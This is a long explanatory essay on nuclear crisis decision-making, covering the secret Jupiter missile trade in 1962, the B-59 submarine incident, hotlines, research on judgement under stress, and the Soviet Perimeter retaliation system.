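On 22 October 1962 Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile bases in Cuba. He demanded that Khrushchev remove the missiles and ordered a naval quarantine to stop more weapons from arriving. Soviet ships did not try to break the quarantine, but work on the bases continued.

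On 26 October Khrushchev sent Kennedy a private letter implying that he would withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. A second letter the next morning added the condition that the United States remove its "analogous means from Turkey", meaning its Jupiter nuclear missiles, which could reach the Soviet Union. Moscow broadcast this letter on the radio. According to *JFK: The Last Speech*, the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, feared an invasion and did not want to wait for the letter to be translated and telegraphed.

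The broadcast saved time, but it made the demand harder to accept, as Kurizaki's model would predict. If Kennedy agreed, the American public and the NATO allies would see him giving up an ally's missiles under pressure.

Khrushchev may have made the new demand partly because of muddled back-channel messages. According to an essay in The American Interest, two American journalists, Frank Holeman and Charles Bartlett, each met the Soviet military intelligence officer Georgi Bolshakov on 23 October on behalf of Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general. Both seem to have suggested trading the Jupiters for the missiles in Cuba. The president had apparently not authorised the suggestion, since he had said a day earlier that he would discuss the Jupiters only after Moscow agreed to withdraw its missiles. The essay argues that Bolshakov's report, along with a newspaper column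 proposing the same trade, probably encouraged Khrushchev to ask for it publicly.

Another journalist, John Scali of ABC News, was talking to Aleksandr Feklisov, the KGB's station chief in Washington. According to *KGB documents*, Feklisov repeatedly asked Scali to confirm that he spoke for the White House. It is still unclear whether Feklisov was acting on instructions. Governments use messengers like these because they can disown them later, but for the same reason the other side can't be sure who is making the offer.

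### "A request, and not an ultimatum"

On the afternoon of 27 October, the White House learned that an American U-2 reconnaissance plane had been shot down over Cuba and its pilot killed. Pressure grew on Kennedy to order an air strike or an invasion. At sea, American ships were harassing a Soviet submarine, B-59, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Kennedy decided to accept the terms of the first letter in writing and deal with the second in secret. That evening he sent his brother to talk to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin.

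Dobrynin described the meeting the same night in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (1962). Robert Kennedy told him that if American planes began returning fire over Cuba, they would start a chain reaction that would be very hard to stop and could lead to war. If the United States bombed the missile bases, Soviet specialists might die, and Moscow would strike back somewhere in Europe. Kennedy also mentioned, as if in passing, that some of the generals were "itching for a fight". Much of this was a warning about losing control, similar to Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance.

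He then offered to end the quarantine and promise not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union stopped work on the bases and made the missiles unusable under international supervision. Dobrynin asked about Turkey. Kennedy replied that the president saw no insurmountable difficulty in removing the Jupiters, but that it would take four or five months and the president could say nothing publicly. Apart from the two brothers, only two or three people in Washington knew. Kennedy wanted an answer the next day, which he called "a request, and not an ultimatum".

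Khrushchev and Robert Kennedy later gave different versions of this conversation, which the National Security Archive published alongside the cable.

| | Dobrynin's cable (1962) | Robert Kennedy's *Thirteen Days* (1969) | Khrushchev's memoirs (1970 and 1974) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Jupiters | The president would agree to remove them, in secret | No trade, but they would be gone soon after the crisis | The president would remove them in exchange |
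| The deadline | A request for a reply the next day | A commitment by the next day, or the United States would remove the bases itself | An appeal for Khrushchev's help |
| The American military | Some hotheads among the generals | No mention of pressure from the generals | Might overthrow the president |

The cable is the best of the three sources on the trade. Dobrynin wrote it within hours, for a government that needed to know exactly what was on offer. In 1989 Theodore Sorensen, a former Kennedy speechwriter who had edited *Thirteen Days*, admitted that Robert Kennedy's diary was "very explicit" that the Jupiters were part of the deal, and that he had cut this from the book. The cable does not mention a coup. Khrushchev was recalling Dobrynin's report years later, and may have misremembered a remark about eager generals as a warning of one.

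### Had Khrushchev already decided?

On 28 October Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles. The American Interest essay argues that the secret offer did not persuade him, because he had already told the Presidium he would give in before Dobrynin's cable arrived. On this account, he feared that the crisis would escalate and had evidence that the United States was preparing for war.

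The official notes of that day's meeting, in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol* (1962), fit this explanation. Khrushchev told his colleagues that he had ordered a retaliatory strike in case of an attack, and that "we agree to dismantle the missile installations". According to the archive, he probably assumed Kennedy's patience was at an end. But notes this brief can't show how firm the decision was before the cable came, or what Khrushchev would have done if the crisis had lasted another week.

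If the essay's order of events is right, the Jupiter offer did not cause Khrushchev's basic decision. The meeting with Dobrynin could still have affected what happened next. Even by the essay's account, the cable, with its warning of war, strongly reinforced the decision and encouraged Moscow to hurry. Speed mattered that weekend because another lost plane could have led to an American attack.

Robert Kennedy's warning may have been sincere. On 29 October the president told two of his military chiefs, "We had decided Saturday night to begin this air strike on Tuesday." He may have been telling them what they wanted to hear, since he was also looking for a way to avoid the strike.

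The offer was a sensible gamble even if it turned out to be unnecessary, because Kennedy did not know what the Presidium would decide. Removing obsolete missiles a few months later was a small concession for even a slightly better chance of avoiding war, provided the deal stayed secret.

### Keeping the secret

Khrushchev tried to get the promise in writing by sending the president a letter that linked the Jupiters to Cuba. Robert Kennedy returned the letter on 30 October. Dobrynin (1962) reported in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin* that Kennedy said such a document could do "irreparable harm" to his political career if it ever surfaced. Kennedy offered his word instead, and pointed out that the president had kept an earlier oral promise to withdraw American troops from Thailand.

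Moscow therefore had to rely on an unwritten promise from an adversary. But Washington had reasons to keep it. If the Jupiters had stayed in Turkey, Khrushchev could have revealed the deal, and the Americans would have had trouble making another. The National Security Archive records that the US Air Force began dismantling the missiles in April 1963, close to the schedule Robert Kennedy had given. The Air Force's leaders did not know about the agreement.

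President Kennedy started hiding the trade on the day the crisis ended. The Nation's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* reports that he told former president Harry Truman, "We rejected that." But Burr and Nuti, in *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, quote Henry Kissinger's impression that "almost everyone" in Italy's leadership thought there had been an agreement with Moscow.

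Kurizaki's model fits Kennedy's part in the settlement well, because secrecy let him make a concession that would have done him great political damage in public. It fits Khrushchev's part less well because, although he was also the target of a private threat, he announced his retreat over the radio. Kennedy's concession, which might have made the retreat look like part of a fair exchange, stayed secret.

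Secrecy also left later governments with a misleading example. Until 1989, no senior American official had publicly confirmed the trade, so the crisis seemed to show that Khrushchev had backed down simply because Kennedy stood firm. A related problem, raised in a Tufts University discussion of secret negotiations, is that if talks stay secret for too long, people at home may feel blindsided by the deal and refuse to support it. Kennedy avoided this because he could remove the missiles without asking the public to approve the trade, which would not usually be possible with a peace treaty.

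### Meeting in person

Dobrynin's cable also described Robert Kennedy's manner, which Khrushchev could not have learned from the president's letter. "I've never seen him like this before," Dobrynin wrote. Kennedy was "very upset", did not pick fights as he usually did, and kept returning to how little time there was.

The political scientist Marcus Holmes argues in *Face-to-Face Diplomacy* (2018) that people learn a lot from expressions and gestures that are hard to fake, so a meeting can reveal something about intentions that a written message can't. Nicholas Wheeler argues in *Trusting Enemies* (2018) that repeated meetings can also create a bond of trust, so that leaders stop treating every ambiguous move as a possible trick. Reagan and Gorbachev are the best-known example.

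Experiments on lying give reason to doubt that leaders can reliably judge each other's honesty. The psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of about 200 such studies in 2006 and found that people told lies from truths 54% of the time, when guessing would have been right half the time. If a leader thought there was a 50% chance that his counterpart was honest, then judging him honest with that accuracy would raise the estimate only to 54%. Leaders who meet repeatedly know more about each other than strangers in a laboratory do, but their counterparts also have far more practice at deception.

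Even a sincere leader may be unable to keep his promises. India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, and Pakistan's, Nawaz Sharif, met warmly in Lahore in February 1999. Within months, India discovered Pakistani soldiers near Kargil, on its side of the line dividing Kashmir, and the two countries were fighting. How much Sharif knew about the operation is still disputed. If he knew little, Vajpayee could have judged his intentions correctly and still been surprised.

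Meetings can also make matters worse. When Kennedy and Khrushchev met in Vienna in June 1961, each threatened to go to war over Berlin. According to Trager, Khrushchev then approved most of a KGB plan to tie down American resources around the world, and Kennedy began to take the idea of a nuclear first strike more seriously. The two men understood each other's threats, but neither was willing to back down.

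### Hotlines and the warnings of 2022

Khrushchev's first letter had taken about twelve hours to reach Washington from Moscow and be translated. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, the hotline, which began as a teleprinter. Written messages reduced the risk of mistranslation and gave leaders time to think before they answered.

The hotline had its first major test in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the area to investigate. Without an explanation, Soviet officers might have thought the United States was joining the war. The message was easier to believe than a general promise of good intentions because they could check it by watching where the planes went and whether they attacked anyone.

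A warning about what a government would do later is much harder to check. In September 2022, as Russian forces were losing ground in Ukraine, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said publicly that any Russian use of nuclear weapons would have "catastrophic consequences". He added that American officials had privately told Moscow in more detail what those would be. In November the CIA director, William Burns, repeated the warning in Ankara to Sergei Naryshkin, head of Russia's foreign intelligence service.

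Keeping the details private made it easier for Vladimir Putin to hold back without appearing to obey an American order. It also left Washington free to choose a different response. Trager's reason for treating private threats as credible was weaker here than in 1876, because relations were already so bad that the United States had less to lose by worsening them. The main remaining risk of bluffing was a dangerous Russian reaction.

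Russia did not use nuclear weapons, but this doesn't show that the warnings worked. Burns later said there had been a genuine risk of nuclear use that autumn. By mid-November, Russian forces had retreated from the city of Kherson without a collapse of the front, and China's leader, Xi Jinping, had spoken out against using nuclear weapons. Putin may have held back because of the warnings, because the front held, or because Xi objected. He may also never have come close to giving the order.

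### A missile nobody explained

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan. The missile carried no warhead, landed near the town of Mian Channu and killed nobody. Pakistan's military revealed the incident the next day. India acknowledged it only on 11 March, blaming a technical malfunction during routine maintenance, and later dismissed three air force officers for failing to follow procedures.

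Pakistan complained that India had not immediately told it about the accidental missile launch, although the two armies had a hotline. An Indian officer who called at once could have explained that the launch was an accident, given the missile's likely path and said that no others were coming. Pakistani radar crews could have checked the last two claims within minutes. Those minutes would matter far more in a crisis like the one of May 2025 than they did in a relatively calm month.

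Existing links might also fail just when leaders need them, because of a cyberattack, damage to satellites or a nuclear explosion. The Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation in California, has proposed a backup called CATALINK. Leaders of several nuclear-armed states would exchange short messages through simple, secure devices, over a network that could route around broken connections. The designers want the hardware and software to be open to inspection, so that governments that distrust each other could trust them.

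CATALINK could keep a line open during a war, but the problem in March 2022 was a different one. An official still has to decide to use the line, and may hesitate if he first has to admit that his own side has just fired a missile by mistake.

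## How reliable human judgement is under nuclear pressure

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although officers have seen test data that looked like a mass attack and India has fired a missile into Pakistan by mistake. Some historians credit the skill and caution of the people in charge, and others think the world has been lucky. The outcomes alone can't show which explanation is right, because good judgement and luck can produce the same result. Research on expertise helps by showing which kinds of judgement people can learn to make well.

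### When experience helps

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree when they compared their work, but they mostly agreed. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, while Klein had studied firefighters whose intuition was excellent. They concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that an expert's quick judgement deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the expert must have learned those cues through long practice with rapid, clear feedback.

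Experienced fire commanders meet both conditions, because fires tend to spread in familiar ways and a commander who misjudges a building soon finds out. Long-term political forecasters do not, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts were no better at such forecasts than untrained newspaper readers.

Practice can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed gifted at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands, so he was spreading the disease himself. A leader who gets through several crises by making threats, and concludes that threats are safe, may be learning from equally misleading feedback.

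An engineer who works on missile sensors partly meets the two conditions. The heat of a rocket engine follows known patterns, and so do many of the things that can be mistaken for one. Practice is frequent, since American crews around 1980 discussed new detections several times a day, and feedback is quick because crews soon know whether a missile has landed. None of those detections was an attack, though, so the crews became experienced at recognising tests, space debris and computer faults but had no practice recognising an attack.

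A leader facing nuclear war has had no real practice. No president has received a warning of a real mass attack and then learned whether he responded well. Exercises can teach him the procedure, but any feedback on his decision comes from people who have never seen a nuclear war either. Kahneman and Klein count warfare, along with poker, among the activities in which skill helps despite the uncertainty. That makes sense for conventional war, which offers thousands of battles to learn from. Nuclear war offers no comparable record, because the only nuclear attacks in history were on a country that could not respond in kind.

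People can be expert at one part of a job and poor at another. A review by the psychologist James Shanteau listed photo interpreters among the professionals who develop skill, and intelligence analysts among those who perform poorly despite their experience. Checking a warning resembles photo interpretation, while judging an opponent's intentions resembles intelligence analysis. An officer like Petrov, who has to do both within minutes, may be much better at checking the warning.

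People cannot tell how good their judgement is from how sure they feel. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends on whether the information is consistent, even if it is poor. Repeated weak evidence therefore tends to make people too confident. NORAD's simulated attack of November 1979 was evidence of this kind, because the same false data appeared on the screens of four command posts.

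People are also inconsistent. In a 1970 study, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic from their test results, and built a simple statistical model of each clinician's judgements. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, apparently because a model applies the same rules every time. If officers vary as much as clinicians do, one correct decision is weak evidence of how the same officer would handle the next alarm.

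### Submarine B-59

On 1 October 1962, four Soviet diesel submarines left their base near Murmansk for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. The National Security Archive (2012) reports that the captains had oral instructions to use it if an American attack holed the hull.

Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, sailed aboard B-59 and described the voyage in a 1997 talk, translated as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*. The temperature inside the submarines was about 50°C, and over 60°C in the hottest compartments. The crews had too little drinking water, and many sailors fainted. Radio contact with Moscow was unreliable, so the officers followed the crisis through snatches of American public broadcasts.

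On 27 October an American naval group surrounded B-59 and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. Washington had told the Soviet Foreign Ministry what the charges meant, but the submarine commanders later said the message never reached them. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intelligence team on board, compared the explosions to sitting in a metal barrel while somebody hit it with a sledgehammer. B-59 surfaced that night with its batteries almost flat. American planes flew low over it, shining searchlights and firing past it.

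The captain, Valentin Savitsky, seems to have ordered his crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. The accounts disagree about when he did so and what stopped him.

| Account | What Savitsky did | What Arkhipov did |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine commanders' draft report, December 1962 | No mention of any incident on B-59 | No mention |
| Arkhipov's talk, 1997 | On the surface, searchlights blinded him and he could not give orders until he saw that the plane was firing past the boat | No mention |
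| Orlov, published in 2002 | Underwater, he ordered the torpedo made ready, then calmed down and surfaced | Savitsky consulted him and the political officer |
| Ryurik Ketov, captain of another submarine, 2012 | On the surface, he ordered a dive and the torpedo made ready, but a signals officer was blocking the stairs | Saw that the Americans were signalling and called him back |
| Anatoly Leonenko, B-59's torpedo officer, as retold by the historian Serhii Plokhy | He ordered the torpedo made ready twice, first underwater and then on the surface | Saw the Americans signal an apology and stopped the preparations |

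The first order is better supported. National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov* contains Orlov's version, and Peace News reports that Leonenko and the submarine's navigator, Viktor Mikhailov, agree with him that Savitsky gave the order underwater and then changed his mind. The evidence for a second order on the surface is weaker. Ketov was not on board, and the National Security Archive notes that neither Orlov, Leonenko nor Mikhailov saw what happened on the conning tower. Arkhipov did, and he did not mention the torpedo. His silence is not good evidence that nothing happened, because he was angry about a newspaper report of the incident that he thought was meant to defame the Soviet military.

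In the popular version, three officers voted and Arkhipov alone refused to fire. Orlov describes a consultation but mentions no vote, and Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis* notes that Plokhy's history does not confirm one either. Thomas Blanton, then director of the National Security Archive, did much to spread the popular version. In 2002 he gave reporters what he called the "sound bite" that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*.

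Other historians are more sceptical. In Meduza's *Closer now than ever* (2024), Sergey Radchenko said the evidence was not particularly convincing. He said Russian files declassified in 2022 contained nothing about the incident, but that this alone proved nothing. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis at Sea*, Voorhees (2023) compared nine published accounts and found many contradictions. He concluded that nobody involved deserved to be called the man who saved the world, and that the peaceful outcome was not due to good luck.

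Arkhipov probably helped to calm Savitsky. If Ketov and Leonenko are right, he could do so partly because he was better informed, since he was still on the bridge and could see the signal lamp while Savitsky was on his way below. Arkhipov said that if the captain had instinctively ordered a dive, nobody would have asked afterwards whether the plane had been firing at the submarine or around it.

### Stress, sleep and illness

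Savitsky was exhausted and thought war might already have begun. Laboratory research is only a limited guide to how someone in his position will behave. In some experiments where people learn by trial and error which option gives the largest reward, stress makes their choices worse. In others it improves some aspects of their decision-making or has no effect. Methods also vary, and some researchers create stress by telling participants that they will soon have to speak in public, which is a much milder threat than depth charges.

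Studies of experts under time pressure are more useful. Klein found that fire commanders usually considered only one option, imagined how it would work, and went ahead if they saw no problem. This method is fast, and it works well for them because they have enough experience to think of a good option first. A president with six minutes might decide in much the same way, but without the experience. The first option he considered could simply be the first one the head of Strategic Command described.

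The order of the briefing could also matter because a president who heard about the largest strike first might come to see a medium-sized one as restrained. A similar effect occurs when people estimate prices. If researchers first ask them whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, they later give much higher estimates of the price than if the question mentions $30,000. Kahneman and Klein write that the estimates can differ by half the gap between the two figures, and that people confidently deny that the number in the question influenced them.

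Stress can also make people misread equipment that is working properly. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's air defence system correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. They were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and expected an air attack. Navy investigators concluded that stress and this expectation had probably distorted how they read the data.

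A president woken by an alarm at night would also have to think clearly just after waking. In 2006, Adam Wertz and colleagues tested nine volunteers on simple sums. The volunteers did worse just after waking from a full night's sleep than later in the study, after more than 24 hours awake. The worst of the effect passed within about ten minutes, but a president might have to decide sooner.

Leaders may also be ill or drunk. On 11 October 1973, two weeks before American forces went to DEFCON 3, the British prime minister asked to speak to Nixon. Kissinger wanted to delay the call because Nixon had been "loaded" when Kissinger last talked to him. Yuri Andropov was in hospital with kidney failure during Able Archer 83. The Twenty-fifth Amendment to the US constitution allows the vice-president, with a majority of the cabinet, to take over from an unfit president, but they could hardly do this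 in the few minutes after a missile warning.

Poor health does not always impair judgement. Kennedy took steroids for Addison's disease, a failure of the adrenal glands, and strong drugs for back pain. The historian Robert Dallek examined his medical records and found no sign that either treatment affected his handling of the missile crisis.

### What advisers add

Good advisers can make up for some of a leader's weaknesses. Suppose five advisers each have a 70% chance of reading a situation correctly and make up their minds independently. A majority will be right about 84% of the time. If four of them agree with whoever speaks first, the group will be right only 70% of the time, and their agreement may make the leader more confident.

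The psychologist Irving Janis used the term "groupthink" for the tendency of close-knit groups to suppress doubts. One of his main examples was the support of Kennedy's advisers for the Bay of Pigs invasion, the failed landing of Cuban exiles in 1961. Kennedy ran his meetings differently during the missile crisis and stayed away from some so that people would argue more freely. On the first day, most of his advisers favoured an air strike. By the time he spoke to the public six days later, he had chosen the quarantine. If he had needed to decide in half an hour, he would have had only their first reactions.

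Requiring several officers to agree before firing a weapon has a similar weakness. The senior officers on B-59 were all hot, tired and cut off from Moscow, so they were more likely to make the same mistake.

### Experiments on nuclear decisions

Sagan and his fellow political scientist Benjamin Valentino tested whether Americans would object to using nuclear weapons in a war. *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) updated the choice President Truman faced in 1945. In their scenario, the United States was at war with Iran and could either continue an invasion that might kill 20,000 American soldiers or bomb an Iranian city to force a surrender. Depending on the version, the bombing was a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, a conventional strike that would kill the same number, or a nuclear strike that would kill two million.

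Most people preferred either of the smaller strikes to the invasion. According to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*, fewer than half preferred the strike that would kill two million, but just over 59% said they would support the president if he ordered it. About as many said they would support him if he ordered a nuclear strike that killed 100,000. Sagan and Valentino concluded that public opinion was unlikely to seriously constrain a president considering nuclear weapons in a war.

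Support for a nuclear strike might be lower in a real war. Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* notes that the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave no opinion in the scenario, whereas in reality foreign policy experts would probably speak out as soon as anyone seriously proposed a strike. The respondents were also judging an attack on a country without nuclear weapons, so they did not have to worry about nuclear retaliation against American cities.

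In a virtual-reality study by the political scientist Sharon Weiner and the physicist Moritz Kütt, each participant played a president who learns that nuclear missiles are approaching the United States and has 15 minutes to respond. According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, they ran the study between September and December 2021 with Princeton students and policy professionals from Washington. The strikes participants could choose would kill between 5 and 45 million people, according to *15 Minutes to Save the World* from IFSH, Kütt's research institute in Hamburg.

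Most participants chose to strike back. Kütt told a Guardian reporter that they "picked an escalatory option" and that very few people decided not to respond, in an article ISPR reposted as *'15 minutes to save the world'*. The simulation ended when an aide displayed the launch codes, so participants never learned what would have followed.

These results do not show that a real president would do the same. Presumably few participants had any experience of command, and the list of three strike plans may have made retaliation seem like the expected answer. However, a real president would also choose from a prepared list of strikes, and may be influenced by it in the same way.

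In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Reid Pauly examined the records of 26 declassified wargames and found that American officials and officers were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents that had none. Thomas Schelling ran similar games about Berlin in 1961, and one player said he was most struck by the players' inability to get a fight started.

The officials may have been more restrained because of their experience, but they also faced a different situation. They could argue in teams, and their opponents could respond to what they did. Weiner and Kütt's participants had to decide alone within minutes, with missiles already in the air. To separate the effects of experience and situation, researchers would have to put officials and members of the public through the same scenarios, although both groups would still know that no lives were at risk.

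### The argument from luck

The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas has argued that several crises ended peacefully for reasons that nobody controlled. A study of close calls that he co-wrote for Chatham House, a London research institute, includes cases in which individuals prevented disaster by disobeying procedures. If following the procedures would have led to disaster, the peaceful outcome is not evidence that they work. Plokhy reaches a similar conclusion about 1962 in *A nuclear crisis is closer than you think*, where he credits "sheer luck" more than Kennedy's wisdom or his back channel to Khrushchev.

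The argument also draws on the fact that historians can study only the crises that the world survived. Suppose officers decided whether an alarm was real by tossing a coin, and every wrong answer led to a war that killed everyone. Any history that got written would be about officers who had guessed right. They would appear to have excellent judgement when they had just been lucky.

How much this matters depends on how many nuclear wars would leave nobody to write history. Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, examined 37 alleged nuclear crises since 1945. If each had carried a 5% risk of nuclear war, the chance of getting through all of them without one would have been about 15%, compared with 96% if each had carried a 0.1% risk. Someone who first thought these two risks equally likely should now be about 87% confident in the lower one.

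If every nuclear war would have killed all the historians, they could only have observed a peaceful record. On a common version of the argument, that record should then leave the odds between a higher and a lower risk at 50-50. But many nuclear wars, especially limited ones, would have left survivors. If nine out of ten would have left someone to record them, the peaceful record still raises confidence in the lower risk to about 86%. The record is therefore decent evidence that the risk per crisis was below 5%, but much weaker evidence that it was 0.1% rather than 1%, because a peaceful record would be likely at either of those risks.

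The surviving records are also incomplete. The political scientist Andrew Bennett points out that secrecy hides some close calls, so the known ones are only a minimum. The submarine commanders, for example, tried to suppress the story of B-59 for almost 40 years. Dramatic stories also attract more attention, which creates a bias in the other direction. Radchenko writes in Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* that historians have an incentive to exaggerate how close the world came to war in 1962, partly because giving a frightening account seems responsible.

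### Caution and safeguards

Tertrais argues that the record mostly reflects good judgement. He examined 12 technical incidents as well as the 37 crises, and found that the people in charge of nuclear weapons had nearly always been careful. He rated the incidents from "not-so-close" to "very distant".

There is good evidence that Soviet leaders were cautious in 1962. When Fidel Castro hinted at a nuclear strike on the United States, Khrushchev was horrified and thought Castro must be mad. On 22 October Moscow also forbade its commander in Cuba, Issa Pliyev, to use any of the nuclear weapons on the island. Radchenko told Meduza that this order withdrew Pliyev's existing authority to use short-range weapons, but in his Engelsberg Ideas essay he concluded that Pliyev probably never had that authority. The main evidence that Pliyev had it is a draft order from September that nobody signed or sent.

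Radchenko thinks that both leaders' experience of the Second World War, in which Khrushchev lost a son, made them more careful. If Radchenko is right, later leaders without that experience might not be as careful.

B-59 would have caused a nuclear war only if Savitsky's order had reached the torpedo crew, the crew had fired, and the United States had responded with nuclear weapons. Radchenko agrees with another historian that the chance of all this was "exceedingly small". But nobody can say how Kennedy would have reacted. The torpedo had an explosive power of about ten kilotons, enough to damage much of the American naval group. Up to 72 nuclear-armed bombers were in the air at any time during the crisis.

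Human safeguards, like sensors, protect less when they share a weakness. If three people each have a 10% chance of letting an error through, only one error in a thousand will get past all of them. Now suppose that one error in ten happens during a severe crisis, when fear raises each person's chance of failure to 50%. About 13 errors in a thousand will then get through, nearly all of them during a crisis.

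Luck and good judgement can also contribute to the same outcome. In Ketov's account of B-59, Savitsky, the captain, could not get below quickly because the signals officer and his equipment were blocking the stairs. This accidental delay gave Arkhipov time to see that the Americans were signalling and to call Savitsky back.

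## Systems built to retaliate without leaders

Arkhipov could act as a safeguard only because he was alive and on board. Retaliation also depends on people, because someone with the authority to order it has to survive the first attack. An enemy might therefore attack the leaders first, a strategy called decapitation. If killing them had a 90% chance of preventing retaliation, the attacker would face only a 10% risk of retaliation, whether ten missiles survived or a thousand.

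The Soviet Union was especially exposed because so few people could order retaliation. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, points out that losing the top leaders and the central command post could have made retaliation impossible. Soviet planners also believed that the Pershing II missiles in West Germany could kill the leadership within minutes. Leaders who expect to die that quickly have a reason to launch on warning, or even to strike first.

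A government can prepare for decapitation by giving orders in advance, as British prime ministers do in their letters to submarine commanders. It can also delegate the authority to retaliate. Blair (1993) wrote in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that American commanders had this authority from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. The Soviet Union delegated to a small crew in a bunker, and built a system called Perimeter to determine when the crew's authority began and to transmit the crew's order.

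### How Perimeter works

*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) explains that in peacetime, Soviet nuclear forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order until leaders sent a "preliminary command". If the early warning system reported an attack, a duty officer would set up a conference call, probably between the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would send the command from their Cheget briefcases. The command opened the channels for a launch order and authorised a reserve command post to give that order if the leaders died. Because it launched nothing by itself, leaders could send it on fairly weak evidence or, in a severe crisis, before any alarm.

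The reserve post could use its authority only under two further conditions. First, sensors measuring radiation, ground tremors and air pressure had to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, according to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026). Second, the post had to establish that it had lost contact with the leaders and with the General Staff's central command post. As long as the link worked, the decision stayed with the leaders.

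If both conditions held, the bunker crew could fire the command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. The rockets would fly over the missile fields and broadcast the launch order and unlocking codes for 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in silos could then launch without any action by their crews, even if the attack had killed them or cut every other communication line. Submarines and bombers could probably receive the signal too.

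A Soviet missile test that American intelligence tracked on 13 November 1984 was an exercise of Perimeter, Blair later learned, though it had looked ordinary. The General Staff sent a coded message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow, which passed a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of missile silos in Kazakhstan, and an SS-18 there launched towards Kamchatka 40 minutes after the rocket had launched.

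### Who decides in the bunker?

Much of what outsiders know about Perimeter comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet rocket forces officer who helped develop it. After Yarynich's death, Hoffman (2012), a journalist and historian of the Cold War arms race, wrote that Yarynich had taken personal risks to break through the secrecy and point out the dangers. Podvig relies on Yarynich's 2003 book to describe the preliminary command, the requirement for confirmed explosions and the reserve post's check that the leaders were gone.

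According to David E. Hoffman's *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, published on his website, Soviet planners drew up a fully automatic system, had second thoughts, and built a semi-automatic one instead. It left the decision to retaliate to three duty officers in a globe-shaped concrete bunker deep underground.

Other details are inferred. The 2001 chapter says that the detection network "apparently" includes seismic sensors, and that leaders would "probably" authorise the reserve post when they sent the preliminary command. The blog Russian Defense Policy notes a competing claim that the designers considered such sensors but never built them in. Podvig says nobody knows how much freedom the operators had. They were a safeguard if they could wait or refuse, but added little to what a machine would do if their orders were to launch whenever the conditions held.

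Blair described a more automatic system, in which a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and machines did the rest. But the chapter reports that the Soviet Union rejected a version that would have fired the command rockets by itself unless someone stopped it in time, because there might be nobody able to do so. Podvig cites Soviet documents showing that the leadership never gave the automatic mode enough support and that the system never operated that way. These documents are better evidence than Blair's interviews on whether a person had to act, though not on how much choice that person had. The chapter draws heavily on Blair and Yarynich, and Podvig draws heavily on Yarynich, so the agreement among these accounts on other points is weaker evidence than it looks.

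Even less is public about Perimeter today. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) reports that the commander of Russia's rocket forces confirmed in 2011 that it was still on duty. The paper also mentions a claim that artificial intelligence software runs Perimeter's central component, but calls it unconfirmed. Vladimir Putin told officials in 2020 to keep upgrading nuclear command and control, however modern it already was (The Moscow Times, 2020). Russia insists that a human is always in control of Perimeter, according to *Will humans and/or machines save us from nuclear doomsday?* (Clingendael Spectator, 2021), but outsiders cannot check this.

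### Did it make launch on warning unnecessary?

Perimeter's defenders say it was meant to calm Soviet leaders. A general secretary who knew that retaliation would follow his death could wait to see whether an alarm was real, instead of launching before any missiles landed.

The best support comes from Gennady Khromov, who worked on Soviet strategic programmes from the 1960s. He wrote notes by hand in a copy of the Russian edition of the book Podvig edited, and Podvig published two of them through the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019). Khromov wrote that leaders would use the minutes after a warning to prepare a response, but could order it "only after first nuclear explosions" on their territory. Podvig concludes that nobody would have launched anything because of the 1983 or 1995 alarms alone.

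Khromov's notes also help explain why other accounts disagree. The Federation of American Scientists describes Soviet command as built for launch on warning, and says that in 1995 Russian officers recognised their mistake perhaps two minutes before the deadline for a decision. The 2001 chapter also listed launch on warning as a main Soviet option. The confusion may come from a Russian term that writers often take to mean launch on warning. Khromov defined it as firing during an attack, after the first warheads had landed, and Podvig concludes that the usual reading is apparently wrong. If Khromov was right, there was no such deadline in 1995 unless Russia had changed the Soviet rule.

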